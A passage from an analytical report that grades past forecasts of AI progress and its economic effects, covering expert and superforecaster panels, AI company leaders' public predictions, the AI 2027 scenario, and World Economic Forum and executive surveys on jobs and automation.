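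In its first and eighth waves, LEAP asked panellists how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of other technologies. The scale they used puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century") and agriculture at level 9 ("technology of the millennium"). Panellists gave a probability for each level, and the institute calculated an average from these probabilities.

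Among panellists who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely grew from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

These are modest changes for nine months in which AI passed several of the panel's forecasts years early. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than that and 11% moved down. But a panellist could accept that AI was improving faster than expected and still think companies and governments would be slow to use it. The eighth wave also ended in May, before the parity result and the Navier–Stokes solution, so its answers don't reflect either result.

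Superforecasters shifted their forecasts further than experts did and now expect faster progress on several questions, whereas in the 2022 tournament they expected slower progress than experts on every AI benchmark reported. Their median year for an AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success is 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Their median date for artificial general intelligence is 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster gives a 70% chance, and the median expert 62%, that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050.

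### The AI Digest survey

The 421 people in the AI Digest survey were unlike LEAP's panellists. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

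Respondents made forecasts for the end of 2025. The starting scores in the table below include OpenAI's o3 model where it had a result, although some respondents answered before the organisers had added it. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
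| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

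The medians for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right, although the RE-Bench result covers only five of its seven tasks. Respondents somewhat overestimated the SWE-bench Verified result and underestimated the OSWorld result, which Epoch AI raised from 66.3% to 72.6% after first publishing its analysis. The largest benchmark error was 20 points, on Cybench. Based on the few dozen explanations respondents gave, Epoch AI suggests that some treated Cybench as hard without extending its past trend, and that others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

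The revenue forecast was about half the actual figure, partly because its starting value was out of date and used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total at the end of that year was around $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. That is still more than $8 billion too low, because revenue grew by a factor of 4.8 in one year.

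Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, mainly because respondents underestimated how much a model could help a non-expert with biological weapons.

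Public concern was the only quantity for which the forecast was less accurate than assuming no change. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people with good records of forecasting AI earned them mostly on technical questions, where extending a steady trend works well. The essay's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that correctly described chatbots developing into agents but was mostly wrong about politics and culture. Revenue only partly fits this argument because, although it isn't a technical measure, the AI Digest respondents underestimated how much it would change.

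### Who answered, and when

The clearest comparison between the two groups is on FrontierMath, where the AI Digest respondents expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and he describes his forecasts as more bullish than most. So most LEAP panellists seem to have expected a lower score for the end of 2026 than the AI Digest group expected for the end of 2025, even though they made their forecasts more than half a year later.

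The figures each group saw may be part of the explanation. When many of the AI Digest respondents answered, OpenAI had just reported 24% for o3, up from 2%. LEAP's panellists saw a best score of 19% the following summer, which could have looked like a plateau. Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast a point halfway between the old and new trends, and AI progress then followed the new one.

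He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On a steady exponential path, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one surprisingly quickly. Someone who adds the same number of points each year will expect the second step to take five times as long as the first. (A score can't keep doubling as it nears 100%, so the rule works only on the lower part of the scale.)

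Members of the AI Digest group with longer timelines did just as well as those with short ones, so the group's success doesn't show that people with short timelines forecast better. Readers of an AI newsletter may have followed recent results more closely than economists and policy researchers. They also had an easier task, since they forecast about a year ahead, while many of LEAP's questions extend to 2030 or 2040. A fair test would put the same questions to both groups in the same week.

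Even this unusually enthusiastic group badly underestimated revenue, as did the superforecasters Todd cites on 2026. Choosing forecasters who expect rapid progress therefore doesn't prevent underestimates on every measure.

### Todd's comparison of groups

In October 2026, Todd compared the forecasts of several groups with 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. Of these groups, only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

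He also graded his own forecasts. Three of the five formal ones he discusses were within the ranges he had given. The other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low. He had also agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have large effects on growth and employment, and he considers that correct so far.

Todd also examined *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, and ranks it among the most accurate forecasts. Its creators estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as it described. But it underestimated revenue, projecting that the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

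His conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI rests on a few questions that he chose himself. Several of them measure related abilities, so they aren't independent tests. He also had a personal stake in the comparison, since critics of his 2025 article had accused him of believing the hype.

It is hard to say whether experts or superforecasters were more accurate overall, though the general direction of the errors is clearer. Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups mostly agreed in LEAP's first three waves, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress. For the time horizon at the end of 2026, the superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours and the experts' was 3.4. On when AI would beat superforecasters, the superforecasters' median was the closest of the three.

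Two of the three forecasts that Todd counts as within his range were also still unresolved when he wrote. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 seemed on track. He thought his forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies by the same date might prove too high.

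## Public predictions by heads of AI companies and other insiders

The heads of AI companies usually make individual forecasts in interviews and blog posts, so there is no group median to score. Some of them seem to share a view that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who now invests in technology, calls the "San Francisco consensus". On the podcast Moonshots (2025), he described it as the belief that computers would soon replace people in most programming and mathematical tasks. When his hosts mentioned a forecast of an "intelligence explosion" in 2026 or 2027, Schmidt said this was also the consensus, but that its dates were probably "off by one and a half or two times".

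The dates that insiders agree on also change over time. In March 2026, in another interview for Moonshots (2026), Schmidt said the consensus expected AI to start improving itself within two to three years, or by 2028 or 2029. Other insiders have always given later dates. The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as expecting artificial general intelligence in five to ten years, and Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, as expecting human-level AI in about a decade.

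### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Google, told an audience that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The New Republic's longer version of the quote adds, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." His deadline was 2021, or 2026 if he is allowed ten years.

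The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that he found Hinton's argument compelling and that Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading AI researchers on stage with Hinton, raised no objection. Gans distinguishes between Hinton's prediction that AI would diagnose from images without human help and his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on what deep learning could do, but the advice also depended on regulators, insurers and the rest of a radiologist's job, which he knew much less about.

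The advice was wrong. The number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to figures that AI Forecast Ledger cites. In 2025 American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than ten years earlier.

The prediction is harder to grade. Most radiology models look for a single finding in one type of image, so covering even a modest part of a radiologist's day would take dozens of them. Diagnosis also takes up only about a third of that day. A model could therefore beat every radiologist at spotting lung nodules without replacing any of them. AI Forecast Ledger counts the prediction as missed because the workforce grew, but workforce growth is a better test of the advice than of the prediction.

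Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he put his error at about a factor of three. That would move the date to around 2031, which makes it a new forecast.

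### Three predictions for 2025

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and that they might "materially change the output of companies". TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) wrongly attributed a much stronger claim to him.

At the deadline, the computer scientist Cal Newport judged in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that agents hadn't done so. They had become good at programming, but he found nothing comparable for other work. In one example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu. AI Forecast Ledger also records the prediction as a miss. A more generous grader could point to programming, where Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025. Altman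 also said only that it "may" happen, which makes his statement almost impossible to refute. By March 2026 Schmidt was calling 2026 "the year of agents", which would make Altman about a year early.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a more precise forecast in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it was writing "essentially all of the code". A photo caption in Fortune (2025) dropped the "may" and reported him as saying that AI would be writing all code within a year.

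Amodei's 90% forecast was due to come true by September 2025, but he didn't say whose code he meant. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses the interpretation most favorable to him and counts only Anthropic's code. It estimates that seven months after the prediction, AI had written around 50% of the lines that Anthropic's staff had added to shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting every throwaway script would bring the company's total closer to 90%, but few listeners would have understood him that way.

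Redwood Research interprets Amodei's March 2025 forecast that AI would write 90% of code in "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, which gives a squared error of 0.42 if that doesn't happen. Redwood expected Anthropic to reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after the forecast. The forecast was further off for the profession as a whole. In March 2026, Schmidt gave a rough estimate that programming had gone from 80% human work to 80% AI work.

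Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger also counts as missed, though there is no agreed test for this. By the deadline AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad but could still get stuck on a drop-down menu. It has since solved problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, but it still writes research papers that experts reject, so it is smarter than any human only at some kinds of work. Musk's forecasts about his own products are easier to check. In 2019 he was "very confident" that there would be "autonomous robotaxis from Tesla next year", but Tesla missed that deadline by more than four years. The AI critic Gary Marcus puts the quotation near the top of his list in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*.

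### Schmidt on mathematicians and programmers

Schmidt made the most successful of these predictions in the Moonshots interview about the San Francisco consensus, recorded on 5 June 2025. He thought AI "worldclass mathematicians" would likely emerge "in the next one year". Todd reports that Marcus called this forecast "pure fantasy" and counts Schmidt among the few people who foresaw what AI would do in mathematics.

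Two months before the deadline, his prediction seemed to be falling short. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) found that some AI results matched work in professional journals but that none was a major breakthrough. Then in May an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. A Princeton mathematician quoted in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* called it arguably the best-known problem in its field. In July, six weeks after the deadline, AI resolved a problem that had been open since 1939 (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*). The Navier–Stokes result followed in September.

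If one famous result is enough to count as a world-class mathematician, Schmidt's prediction came true weeks before his deadline. If it takes a series of them, the prediction came true about three months late. Someone who thinks a great mathematician must also choose the problems and build new theories could still consider him wrong.

His forecast about programming jobs was much less accurate. Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year* reports a speech on 10 April 2025 in which he predicted that AI would replace "the vast majority of programmers" within a year. He said the whole industry believed this. Eight weeks later, in the interview where he made the mathematics forecast, he said that programmers "don't go away at the moment" and that only junior ones would. Most programmers still had jobs a year after the April speech, so that forecast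 was wrong.

### A miss or a delay

The table shows whether each predicted event happened by the deadline, which is the strict test, and how late it came if it didn't. Todd finds that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, you would have done well to expect it in six to 18.

| Prediction | Deadline | Strict reading | Reading by delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: deep learning does better than radiologists | 2021, or 2026 | Missed | Three times as long, by his own estimate |
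| Musk: AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed | No agreed test |
| Altman: agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed outside programming | About a year |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed | 9 to 15 months instead of 3 to 6, at Anthropic |
| Schmidt: AI replaces most programmers | April 2026 | Missed | Hasn't happened |
| Schmidt: world-class AI mathematicians | June 2026 | Arguably right | Three months at most |

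Measuring how late each forecast was, rather than just marking it as a miss, shows that several of these people had the right idea about where AI was heading. But this test is lenient, because no forecast is ever wrong if the grader extends every deadline until the event happens. Todd's 18-month window was also too short to show that a six-month forecast was three years late. And the same multiple means a longer delay when the forecast covers a longer period. Tripling six months adds one year, while tripling Hinton's five years adds ten, which is enough time for a student put off radiology by his advice to have trained and started work as a radiologist.

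AI Forecast Ledger uses the strict reading. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 predictions and judged one correct, that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. That prediction came from a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who doesn't run an AI company. None of the four settled predictions by insiders was judged correct.

This can't be taken as their usual success rate, because the site is meant to log "the loudest" predictions, and bold forecasts attract more attention and are also more likely to fail. Marcus's "Hall of Fame" deliberately collects failures. Selection can also make a forecaster's record look better, as Schmidt's admirers now remember what he said about mathematics but not about programmers.

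Less famous predictions can turn out differently. In the interview where he made the forecast about code, Amodei also said that Anthropic's models might that year reach the company's third safety level, at which a model could help an unskilled person do work that normally takes a PhD in virology. Anthropic applied that level to a model within the year. A fair tally would include this prediction, even though few people quote it and the company partly controlled the outcome. Compiling such a tally means writing down every dated claim in a fixed set of interviews before anyone knows the results.

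### How the creators of AI 2027 graded it

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because its scenario includes numbers and dates. Two of its creators, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, work at the non-profit AI Futures Project. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculates a pace for each prediction. A pace of 1 means events kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast.

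OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had a leading company reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that value in October. The increase took about six months, rather than the two or three in the scenario. Lifland later estimated the pace at 44% of the scenario's.

The scenario expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the team had published, which contained an error.

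The lowest figure was 17%, for how much AI speeds up AI companies' own software research. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that they had lowered their estimate of the starting point. For example, if a scenario has the speed-up rising from 10% to 20% in a year and it actually rises from 2% to 12%, the gain is ten points in both cases. But measured from the scenario's starting point, only two of the ten expected points count as progress, a pace of 20%. The scenario was still wrong, but more about the starting point in 2025 than about the speed of change since.

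In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They averaged the results within each category and then across categories. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They prefer 65% because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which would otherwise dominate the average. By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate had risen to about 75%. They graded their own work and chose the weights, but they published the individual results, and their preferred method made their predictions look less accurate.

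In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. This estimate assumes that the pace so far will hold through the most dramatic part of the scenario, which events before 2027 do not test.

*AI 2027* would not be a median forecast even if it were graded as perfectly accurate. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defines the modal year as the single most likely year, which can come well before the median. For example, someone might give an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. Their modal year is 2027, but their median is 2029, when the total passes 50%.

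Similarly, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and his colleagues' medians ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning that progress was about four times as likely to be slower than the scenario as faster.

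Detail further lowers the odds that a prediction is right. If a story has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland argues that working through specific events is useful even when any particular one is unlikely.

### Better information or commercial interest

Company heads may give early dates because they know more than outsiders. They see models before release, and OpenAI's unit distance result, for example, came from a model that the public couldn't use. They also have an incentive to give early dates, which attract investors, customers and staff. Either explanation would account for their optimism, so the dates alone aren't enough to distinguish between them.

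Inside information should help most in predicting what models will do in the next year or so, and much less in predicting how hospitals and employers will respond. The predictions above roughly fit that pattern. Schmidt did well on mathematics, and the forecasts about jobs for radiologists and programmers failed. But anyone could have made Schmidt's argument about mathematics in June 2025 without inside information. He argued that mathematics and programming have a simpler language than ordinary speech and need no data from the physical world, so AI could keep improving at them given enough electricity.

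Commercial interest fits better with what Amodei said after his deadline. He told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff checked, Amodei said it held "on many teams". He is unlikely to have lacked information, since he was describing the current state of his own company. Redwood Research notes that he had an incentive to suggest both that his forecast had come true and that AI was moving fast. It is more worried by his failure to admit the miss than by the miss itself. It also says that people often misquote him, and that careful listeners could have got close to the truth from his full answer.

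Financial interest can't be the whole explanation, because people with nothing to sell have given equally early dates. *AI 2027* came from a non-profit whose forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. Kokotajlo pushed his back in 2025, then moved his median for an AI that can replace a company's programmers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Gans, who had no AI product to promote, also believed Hinton's mistaken prediction about radiologists. The investor Vinod Khosla went further, saying that radiologists still practising in ten years would be "killing patients every day" (Dworetzky, 2019). He may have been promoting his investments, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to found and fund AI companies, so he may have invested because he believed it.

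The best evidence would come from comparing company heads' private forecasts, such as those behind their internal plans, with their public statements from the same time. If the private forecasts gave dates just as early, commercial interest would explain little. Outsiders rarely see such forecasts. As a partial substitute, Redwood Research suggests that Anthropic publish exact figures, along with its method of counting, in the formal reports it releases with its models.

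Some larger predictions can soon be checked. In March 2025, Amodei said he was 70 or 80% confident that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any job that a person can do on a computer. Anthropic has also forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives about a 6% chance. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a 2026 interview, Amodei said that AI had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two", a margin wide enough to cover most outcomes of a two-to-four-year forecast.

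## Forecasts by business executives and the World Economic Forum

Business executives, unlike the heads of AI companies, often give their forecasts in surveys, so their forecasts can be scored as a group. The World Economic Forum, which holds the yearly Davos meeting of business and political leaders, has run several such surveys, including one that asked what would happen by 2025.

### Tipping points for 2025

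The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) presents a March 2015 survey about 21 "tipping points", the moments when particular technologies would become mainstream. One of the Forum's expert councils drew up the list. For each tipping point, 816 people chose a period ranging from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or answered "never". The Forum then calculated the percentage who chose ten years or less.

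The survey's respondents were not all executives. The report describes them as executives and experts from information and communications technology, and the World Economic Forum (2015) called them "leading software executives and other experts" in its press release. An article on its website, *5 ways tech shifts are impacting humanity* (2015), also mentions young people and academics.

In the table below, "yes" means that an item's plain wording was true by 31 December 2025, and "no" means that it was not. "Unclear" means the answer depends on how one reads the wording, or on something nobody has measured well. Percentages of people refer to the world population. The verdicts are rough judgements from widely known facts, since the survey had no rules for resolving its questions.

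| Tipping point | Expected it by 2025 | Situation at the end of 2025 | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people wear clothes connected to the internet | 91% | Smartwatches common, connected clothes rare | No |
| 90% of people have free, unlimited storage | 91% | About a quarter of people offline | No |
| 1 trillion sensors connected to the internet | 89% | Roughly 20 billion connected devices, many with several sensors | Unclear |
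| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 86% | Robots already filled prescriptions before 2015, under human pharmacists | Unclear |
| 10% of reading glasses connected to the internet | 86% | Smart glasses a tiny share of all glasses | No |
| 80% of people have a digital presence | 84% | About three-quarters of people online | Unclear |
| First 3D-printed car in production | 84% | Small makers sold cars with large printed parts | Unclear |
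| First government replaces its census with big data | 83% | Denmark had used official registers instead since 1981 | Unclear |
| First implantable mobile phone on sale | 82% | None on sale | No |
| 5% of consumer products 3D-printed | 81% | 3D printing well under 1% of manufacturing | No |
| 90% of people use smartphones | 81% | Roughly 60% | No |
| 90% of people have regular internet access | 79% | About three-quarters | No |
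| Driverless cars are 10% of cars on US roads | 78% | A few thousand robotaxis among more than 280 million vehicles | No |
| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 76% | None | No |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75% | Auditors used AI tools but still ran and signed the audits | No |
| First government collects tax via a blockchain | 73% | Ohio took bitcoin from 2018, through a firm that converted it to dollars | Unclear |
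| Appliances and devices take over half of home internet traffic | 70% | Video still dominant | No |
| More trips by car sharing than by private car | 67% | Private cars far ahead | No |
| First city of over 50,000 people with no traffic lights | 64% | Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, already had none in 2015 | Unclear |
| Blockchains store 10% of global GDP | 58% | Cryptocurrencies worth about $3 trillion, under 3% of GDP | No |
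| First AI on a corporate board | 45% | A few firms have announced one, but its legal status is doubtful | Unclear |

Thirteen of the 21 items clearly didn't happen, and none clearly did. Based on the percentages, and assuming everyone answered every question, the average respondent expected about 16 of the items by 2025. Even if all eight unclear items counted as successes, the total would be only about half that.

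Treating the share of people who expect an event as its probability gives a rough Brier score, although a share and a probability aren't the same. The score is 0.41 if every unclear item counts as having happened and 0.61 if none does. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25.

Most of the unclear items are "firsts", which need only one example to come true. Some had arguably happened before the survey, so people who answered "it has already happened" may have been thinking of a real case. One of these is an AI on a company board, the item that the fewest respondents expected. In 2014, a Hong Kong investment firm announced that it had given an algorithm a vote on its board, though few lawyers would call the algorithm a director.

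The respondents did worst at predicting how widely technologies would spread. Thirteen items required a technology to reach a large share of people, products or traffic, and 11 of those clearly failed. Driverless cars existed as prototypes in 2015 and were carrying paying passengers by 2025, but they were still far below a tenth of American cars. Only 1% of respondents had said that they would never reach that share. Better software was not enough for corporate audits, because companies and regulators still wanted a human auditor to answer for the result.

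Some of the misses were much smaller. According to the report, 43% of people were online in 2015, so reaching 90% in ten years would have required a rise of almost five percentage points a year. The actual rise was about three points a year.

The answers were also inconsistent. On average, respondents expected 90% of people to have free, unlimited, advertising-supported online storage by 2018 but regular internet access only by 2024, although people can hardly use online storage without the internet. At least 12% of respondents must have expected storage, but not internet access, to reach 90% of people by 2025, which suggests that they judged each item separately and quickly.

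No item on the list described a program that could hold a conversation, write an essay or produce code, though hundreds of millions of people were using such programs every week by the end of 2025. The council was responsible for this omission, because respondents could only estimate when the items it gave them would happen.

### How narrow executives' ranges are

*Deep Shift* didn't collect ranges, so it can't directly measure overprecision. The best evidence on overprecision comes from finance. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey's *Managerial Miscalibration* collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from senior finance executives over ten years. The executives gave ranges that should have contained the actual return 80% of the time, but only 36% of the ranges did.

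The ranges were narrow enough to explain this. According to *Overconfident CFOs*, a McGraw Hill textbook note on the study, the executives' stated spread averaged 14.5%, while the middle 80% of actual returns covered 42.2%. If returns follow a normal distribution and the executives' central forecasts were right, a range about a third as wide as it should be would contain the result about 34% of the time, very close to the 36% observed.

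The ten years included the financial crisis, which few people foresaw, but the ranges were also too narrow in calmer periods. When markets were uncertain, executives lowered the bottom of their ranges, but not by enough, and their calibration was worst then.

Ben-David and colleagues found that the executives who were miscalibrated about the stock market were similarly miscalibrated about their own firms' prospects, even though an executive might be expected to know much more about their own company. Stock returns are unusually hard to predict, but the researchers' summary for CEPR, *Managers are miscalibrated*, describes the ranges for firms' own projects as unrealistically narrow too.

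### The Future of Jobs reports

Since 2016 the Forum has also published five reports on how employers expect jobs to change. The estimates cover different periods and different parts of the world's workforce.

| Edition | Period | Jobs lost | Jobs created | Net change | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015–2020 | 7.1 million | 2 million | −5.1 million | 15 economies |
| 2018 | 2018–2022 | 75 million | 133 million | +58 million | Large firms worldwide, without farming |
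| 2020 | 2020–2025 | 85 million | 97 million | +12 million | 15 industries in 26 economies |
| 2023 | 2023–2027 | 83 million | 69 million | −14 million | 673 million jobs |
| 2025 | 2025–2030 | 92 million | 170 million | +78 million | 1.18 billion jobs |

The World Economic Forum's forecasts switched between net job losses and net job gains three times in nine years. Employers' expectations may have changed, but the Forum also changed its samples and methods. The NZ Herald compared the 2020 figures with those from 2018 and reported that the outlook had worsened, with fewer new jobs and more losses. The comparison doesn't establish this because the two estimates covered different periods and groups of workers.

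Press coverage also simplified the causes of the expected job losses. In *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2016), the World Economic Forum attributed them to a mixture of technological, economic, political and demographic change, but IZA World of Labor named only machines in the headline of its summary, *Five million jobs will be lost to machines by 2020, warns WEF*.

The World Economic Forum based its estimates of 75 million jobs lost and 133 million gained, published in *The Future of Jobs Report 2018*, on a survey of 313 firms with about 15 million employees. The percentages these firms gave implied a loss of 0.98 million jobs and a gain of 1.74 million within the sample. The Forum scaled these figures up to all large firms outside farming, so each job lost or gained in the sample became about 76 in the published estimates. It described the published figures as one result from a range of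 estimates.

Scaling survey answers up to job totals can even turn a net loss into a net gain. Employers surveyed for *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* expected declining roles to shrink by 6.4 percentage points of their workforce and emerging roles to grow by 5.7, a net loss of 0.7 points. The report's published totals show 12 million more jobs created than lost.

The latest edition, *The Future of Jobs Report 2025*, draws on 1,043 companies. Each named its main growing, declining and stable roles, then estimated what share of its workforce they made up and how much they would change by 2030. The Forum averaged the expected changes for each role and multiplied the average by official estimates of how many people do that work worldwide. For example, if employers expect a role to grow by 5% and 10 million people hold it, the method adds 500,000 jobs.

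The World Economic Forum's survey works poorly for jobs that large companies seldom provide. Farmworkers have the largest expected growth, with 35 million more jobs by 2030, but the survey targeted companies with at least 500 employees and left out small enterprises and informal work, which account for much of the world's farming. The Forum also lacked figures on occupations in China and assumed that they followed the global pattern.

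Employers expected AI and information processing to account for only 11 million of the 170 million jobs created and 9 million of the 92 million displaced.

The Forum's job totals are hard to check even after the forecast period ends. Employment statistics record how many people work in an occupation, but not how many jobs disappeared because of a particular trend rather than a recession or a pandemic. A country could also gain a million jobs in a year whether or not the losses employers expected had occurred. The Forum's figures also exclude ordinary turnover, in which people leave jobs and are replaced.

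Employers' forecasts of automation are easier to check. In 2020 they estimated that machines did 33% of work tasks, and they expected 47% by 2025. *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* put their estimate at 34%, a rise of one percentage point in three years. The World Economic Forum announced at the time that employers had lowered their forecast to 42% by 2027.

The 2025 edition doesn't show whether the original forecast was right, because the Forum added a third category for tasks done by people and machines together. Employers estimated that 22% of tasks were done mainly by technology, 47% by people and 30% by both. Splitting the shared tasks evenly would give machines 37%, well below the forecast of 47%, but counting them all as machine work would give 52%. The editions also surveyed different companies, and all the figures are executives' estimates.

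In 2023, employers expected moderate growth in graphic design jobs, but by 2025 they placed graphic designer just outside the ten fastest-declining roles. The Future of Jobs Report 2025 links this change to what generative AI can do. ChatGPT and the first popular image generators were already available when the 2023 edition came out, so executives took some time to work them into their plans.

### Expectations for their own firms

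Newer surveys ask executives about AI at their own companies, where they should know most. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI's effects over the past three years and their expectations for the next three.

*Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports that more than 90% of executives said AI had had no effect on employment, and 89% said it had had none on labour productivity (output per worker or hour). The average productivity gain was 0.29%. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and cut employment by 0.7%, mostly through less hiring.

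The executives therefore expected a productivity gain almost five times as large as the one they had just seen. They could turn out to be right, since AI models were improving fast and many firms had only begun to use them. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, but only for about an hour and a half on average. But the forecast resembles the one about automation in 2020, when employers also expected a large change after a small one.

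A second survey, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), found more progress. Nearly 750 corporate executives were surveyed, and the results showed productivity gains that were largest in finance and high-skill services. More than half of the firms had invested in AI, and executives expected the gains to strengthen during 2026. Both surveys' results can be true, because an average gain can be positive even if most firms see none.

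Both surveys compare what executives say has happened with what they expect next, so neither measures how accurate their forecasts are. The forecasts in *Firm Data on AI* can't be checked until around the start of 2029. A proper test would compare each firm's forecast with its later payroll and output records. Executives' own reports are a weaker check, since a manager who championed an AI project may overestimate what it achieved.

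Executive polls are most useful as a record of what firms are doing and planning now. Executives know their own budgets, so a central bank has reason to pay attention when a poll finds that many firms intend to hire less. The automation forecasts and the narrow ranges for firms' own projects both suggest that polls are much weaker evidence that firms will carry out their plans. Executives have no similar advantage in predicting the technology itself, and the respondents to *Deep Shift* were badly wrong despite working in the industry.

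### PwC's $15.7 trillion

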